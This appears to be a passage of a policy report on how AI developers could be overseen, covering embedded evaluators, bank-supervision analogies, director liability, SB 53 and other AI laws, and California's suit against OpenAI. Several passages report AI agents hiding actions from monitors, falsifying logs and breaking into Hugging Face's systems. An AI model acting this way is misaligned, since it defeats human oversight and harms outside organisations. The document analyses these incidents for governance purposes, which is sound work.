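In an earlier trial, deeper access helped outside evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test it, with access to OpenAI's code, documents and some technical staff. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production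 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Even a perfect monitor would miss an agent's misbehavior in the remaining 6% to 25%.

In this trial, closer access came with less public disclosure. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. AI companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, since the same few organisations work inside several competing companies. But a company could protect its secrets by letting evaluators see everything and restricting what they take away. OpenAI applied such a restriction in this trial by keeping the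 evaluators' devices on its premises.

Anthropic has also moved towards the permanent access Amodei promised, but has not clearly provided it. In September it announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating the four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and it left open the possibility of a longer stay, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). Both that investigation and the study of AI research were temporary arrangements for particular questions.

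The Blaze, a partisan outlet, also questions METR's independence. METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, so METR has historical ties to people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The field is so small that almost any qualified evaluator would have similar ties. METR has published criticisms of both companies, which suggests that it isn't simply doing them a favour, but its independence would matter less if there were more competent evaluators.

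### Inspectors who can order a stop

Amodei cited bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators. Supervisors do work inside large banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these supervisors have powers missing from Anthropic's plan. A worried supervisor can ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order. She can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital, and ultimately the authorities can take away its licence. Bankers answer her questions partly because they know these measures can follow.

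A bank also can't cut off its supervisor's funding after a critical report, because the money comes from the state or from a compulsory levy. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had no such protection. Enron paid it millions of dollars a year, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its assessments, but it still needs the AI company's permission for access.

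Supervisors with strong powers can fail to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had taken many smaller measures, but it had never used its strongest powers by the time the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Closing a large bank is so disruptive that a supervisor always has a reason to wait. A supervisor who could halt the launch of a major AI model would face similar pressure.

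An AI supervisor would also lack the reasonably clear standard that bank examiners have. A bank must hold a certain amount of capital for each type of loan, and an examiner can calculate whether it does. Nobody has an equivalent number for how safe a model is. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same test results, so whoever had the power to stop releases would have a great deal of discretion. It would be more manageable to start with a short list of checkable conditions, such as whether the monitors were running.

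Banking supervision sometimes began without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among its members, examined any member rumoured to be in trouble and could suspend or expel it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think supervision of AI companies could likewise begin with a contract. They accept that a contract would bind only willing companies, and would be weakest when stopping threatened years of work.

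### A decision record, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, but the proposals are specific enough to judge on their merits.

A company would write a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that a junior engineer could object safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would ask whether the decision had been reasonable on the evidence at the time. Judging leaders only by results would encourage them to avoid decisions that are justified but risky.

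Such a record becomes a formality if staff fill it in after the decision, when the objection can no longer change anything. It also fails if it covers only the final release. The most important choice in OpenAI's case was arguably the June 27 decision to let a test continue, and that decision probably looked too small to need a record.

The independent supervisor would be a team inside each company, with the same access as an employee. The companies would pay into a common fund run by a separate body, so that no company could punish its own inspectors. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, a release above a set level of capability, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment. A company could make the supervisor ineffective by setting those limits so high that nothing reached them, by adding exceptions to the access agreement until they covered everything sensitive,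 or by keeping the right to choose or dismiss the inspectors.

One clock would measure how long each new generation of models takes to build, and a second would measure how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, and the only inspection team needs five months to check each one. The team finishes checking the first model five months after it is ready, and the delay grows by a month with each generation. By the time the team finishes checking the fifth model, nine months after it is ready, the company has already built two more. The findings may still be correct, but they come too late to help the company decide whether to build the next model.

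Hiring a second team would remove this backlog, so a widening gap may only mean that a company spends too little on checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the ratio of the two times as a measure of safety, because the length of a check doesn't determine its quality. They propose that each company publish in advance what inspectors must finish before the next step can begin.

A company that controlled the clocks could start the building clock late or define the check so narrowly that it always finished on time. The supervisor would therefore keep both clocks and the original logs. Until a supervisor existed, a company could publish its own times and the definitions it used, so outsiders could at least see when the definitions changed.

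## What law and courts add

Laws bind companies whether or not they agree, while an inspector working under a contract can enter only the companies that sign one. A law can stop a decision before it takes effect, force a company to disclose it, or punish the company afterwards. At the end of 2026, the laws that applied to American AI companies mostly forced disclosure or punished companies afterwards, and seldom stopped a decision.

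### Directors' duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe them. This includes a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in *In re Caremark* (1996). A shareholder who sues for breach of this duty must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. This means the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for bringing serious dangers to the board's attention, or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

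*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case of a board with no system for monitoring a critical risk. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died in 2015. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to tell it about such problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholder's suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for a reported $60 million.

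By the same reasoning, directors of an AI developer should probably make some effort to monitor dangerous behaviour by its models. That standard is easy to meet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee would each count as an effort, so a shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew of a danger and deliberately did nothing. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, warnings reached executives and incident responders, but nobody has shown that they reached the committee. Members who did not know of the warnings could not have acted on them, and their ignorance would also protect them in court. Executives face more legal risk, because a 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upwards.

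Most oversight suits fail before any witness testifies. They are derivative suits, so a shareholder must usually show that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The shareholder also needs specific facts about what the board knew, but does not yet have any right to question witnesses or search emails.

Courts have been reluctant to apply directors' duty of oversight to ordinary business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis. A board that let a chief executive buy far too much compute would probably be safe for the same reason. In 2022 a judge dismissed a similar suit over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders had not claimed that the company broke any law. AI safety statutes passed in other states therefore matter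 in Delaware, because a shareholder has a much stronger case against directors who knowingly let a company violate one.

Delaware made some shareholder suits harder in March 2025. Previously, if a controlling shareholder had a personal interest in a deal, the company usually needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders to avoid a full court review of the deal's fairness. For most deals, either approval is now enough. The same law narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before suing, mainly to minutes and other formal board papers. Shareholders can still learn that safety never appears in the minutes, as in *Marchand*, but emails, such as an engineer's warning to an executive, are now harder to get. SpaceX's shareholders face Texas's stricter limits on suits.

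As public benefit corporations, OpenAI and Anthropic must also balance profit against their missions, but only shareholders can sue over that balance, so a hospital harmed by a model could not sue under this rule. In a listed company, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares.

When oversight suits succeed, the directors' insurers often pay. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta leaders settled a suit over users' privacy for $190 million in 2025, seven years after the first shareholders sued. These payments come too late to stop the decisions that led to the suits. The duty of oversight probably does more good by giving other boards a reason to set up a safety committee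 and keep proper minutes.

### What the new AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

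New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act impose similar duties. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
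| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over releases | None | None, after amendments removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases | The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 makes a company's safety policy legally binding but lets the company write it. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, so overriding the Safety Advisory Group would not by itself violate the framework. If he skipped a required review, the company could face a penalty. But the company could also weaken the review requirement beforehand, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

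Vague wording makes such a policy hard to enforce. The company both writes and interprets the rules, so a regulator needs clear language to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that it had complied.

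The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts if it undermines the company's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test meant to elicit it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents falsified some logs, but lawyers could argue over whether that met the other conditions. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the most serious publicly known incident of 2026. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for such break-ins during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

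SB 53's penalties are also small. Suppose that a company gains G by breaking a rule and that the state catches it with probability q. A penalty of F removes the expected gain only if

qF > G.

If an early release is worth $20 million and the state catches one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter it. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 10 minutes at its current revenue. Late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The EU's maximum for OpenAI would be roughly $1.5 billion. Bad publicity adds to both penalties, and one release could involve several violations.

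### Dividing responsibility in Europe

The EU's Code does more than SB 53 to separate the people who take risks from those who check on them. It asks companies to define responsibilities at every level. Some executives are responsible for managing the risks from a model, and a board or another independent body oversees them. Another executive supports and monitors that work, and cannot also run research or product development. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, checks that the arrangement works. Each of them should have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job.

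These rules resemble the three lines model that banks use. They could help at OpenAI, where the chief executive is in charge of both release decisions and the testing budget, though they don't forbid him to make release decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

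The Commission's ability to order a model's withdrawal is the strongest legal power over releases described here. However, a withdrawal order applies only to the EU market, and the Commission doesn't approve each model in advance. The law may also not cover models that have never left a company's research systems, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face were of that kind.

### Protection for people who report

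SB 53 prohibits retaliation against some employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but the company does not have to share them with an officer or director accused in the report.

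Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, so the law can be used to block a dismissal as well as punish it. When deciding whether to grant that relief, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak up.

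The whistleblower protection in California's AI safety law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process. The San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that the definition also leaves out thousands of junior and mid-level staff, outside partners and board members. The criticism is fair, although California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations.

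SB 53 has another gap. It can protect an employee for telling a manager about a danger, but not for telling the outside expert whom the company invited to study it. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak in October. If he gave his warnings about monitoring to his superiors and reasonably believed that they concerned a catastrophic risk, SB 53 may have protected those warnings. But he was accused of communicating improperly with METR, an outside evaluator that is not on the law's list of protected recipients.

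### A power to order a shutdown

California may soon go further. Experts advised the state on a November report that recommends minimum safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The report also proposes a power to limit the use of AI to build its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had already signed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for organisations that verify AI systems.

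UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Under the proposal, officials should use the mildest measure that would work. It is not binding until the legislature passes it.

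The power would have been of little use in July, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and was over before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The report proposes cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and continuous testing by outsiders would help more with that problem, especially if the state chose which auditor examined which company, an option the report suggests the state consider.

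Congress could override much of this. The federal government has so far tried to do so through an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants to let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones.

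Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. Even without a new AI law, congressional subpoenas could expose decisions that companies have kept private.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. Its two claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance laws much older than SB 53. The defendants are OpenAI's business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose committee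 is supposed to oversee safety. Sam Altman is not a named defendant.

OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. A court might count far more violations, but the other remedies probably matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices.

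OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This is a reasonable argument against calling OpenAI uniquely reckless, but similar failures at other companies would not make its testing safe. OpenAI also cannot easily blame the agents, because California law generally bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

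No court has ruled on the claims. California sued four months after the attack, so the suit can punish that decision or change later ones. It may also reveal facts, since the attorney general's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The state had some reason to be lenient. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus.

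A suit can also name the person in charge as a defendant. Florida did this in June when it sued OpenAI and Altman over alleged harm from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A chief executive has more reason to worry about a judgement he might have to pay himself than one the company pays.

### Meta's settlement over children's safety

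Meta's shareholders tried for years to make the company examine how its platforms might harm children, but no proposal could pass against Mark Zuckerberg's votes. States had more success in court. They sued in 2023, claiming that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and had hidden the risks. Meta denied the allegations but settled during the trial in August 2026.

NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) put the cost of the settlement at up to $17 billion over 10 years, and News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) put it at up to $17.1 billion. Meta's own total was about $18 billion. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar measures and making payments of their own. The remaining $12.7 billion or so, spread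 over 10 years, is about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year.

Through his shares, Zuckerberg bears only about 13.5% of that cost, or $1.7 billion. The other shareholders bear $11 billion, including those who had tried to raise the issue. A fine on a company that one person controls falls mostly on people who could not have changed the decision.

The deal's terms on conduct may matter more than the money. Teenagers' accounts will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block at night, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hire an independent auditor who has extensive access and can speak to the attorneys general. These terms bind Zuckerberg in a way that Meta's directors and shareholders could not. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it. A settlement or court order in California's case could similarly require OpenAI to run its monitors during tests,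 and let an outsider report to the state if it did not.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Each company promised to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that the controls work, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive reports from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

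*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also suggested that about 10 people would oversee it. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time.

If the companies keep these promises, several of them will have better oversight than their published safety policies describe. The accord requires the board committee to make sure the company fixes problems, but it doesn't explicitly let the committee halt a release. Musk also elects most of SpaceX's directors, so he could formally keep his promise while choosing the people who check him.

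A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about testing. If a signatory falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, a state could sue over the statement even though nobody could enforce the accord itself.

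### Named managers in British banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank executives, who could blame a committee or claim that nobody had told them of a problem. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators must approve each senior manager of a bank before they take the job, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

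The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group of banks without the regime. The survey is better evidence that banks took the rules seriously than that the rules prevented bad decisions. Firms have complained about slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed to simplify the regime.

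Two cases show how regulators can penalise senior executives personally. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone he had recruited. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job. That same year, another bank, TSB, moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had not made sure the supplier was ready. Regulators fined him £81,620 in 2023, five years after the launch.

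An AI version of the regime would require each company to name the people responsible for releases, testing and compute, and to tell a regulator when those responsibilities changed. OpenAI's chief executive could still let someone else approve a model, but there would be a record of it. The regulator could also reject unsuitable people, which would prevent some bad appointments, but it could punish bad releases only after they happened. The regulator would need to understand AI well enough to judge whether a manager's precautions had been reasonable.

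### Officials who spend public money on AI

Unlike a company's chief executive, US federal officials who control AI budgets can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and generally only for the purposes it approved. Inspectors general audit federal agencies and report to Congress, but they cannot block a payment, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors. The use of federal money as leverage over AI policy is also in dispute. Trump's executive order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a fund that Congress had created for broadband, Broadband Breakfast reported. Congress can forbid such a condition in its next spending bill, and a state that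 loses money can sue, but in the meantime a state legislature that needs the money may weaken its AI law.
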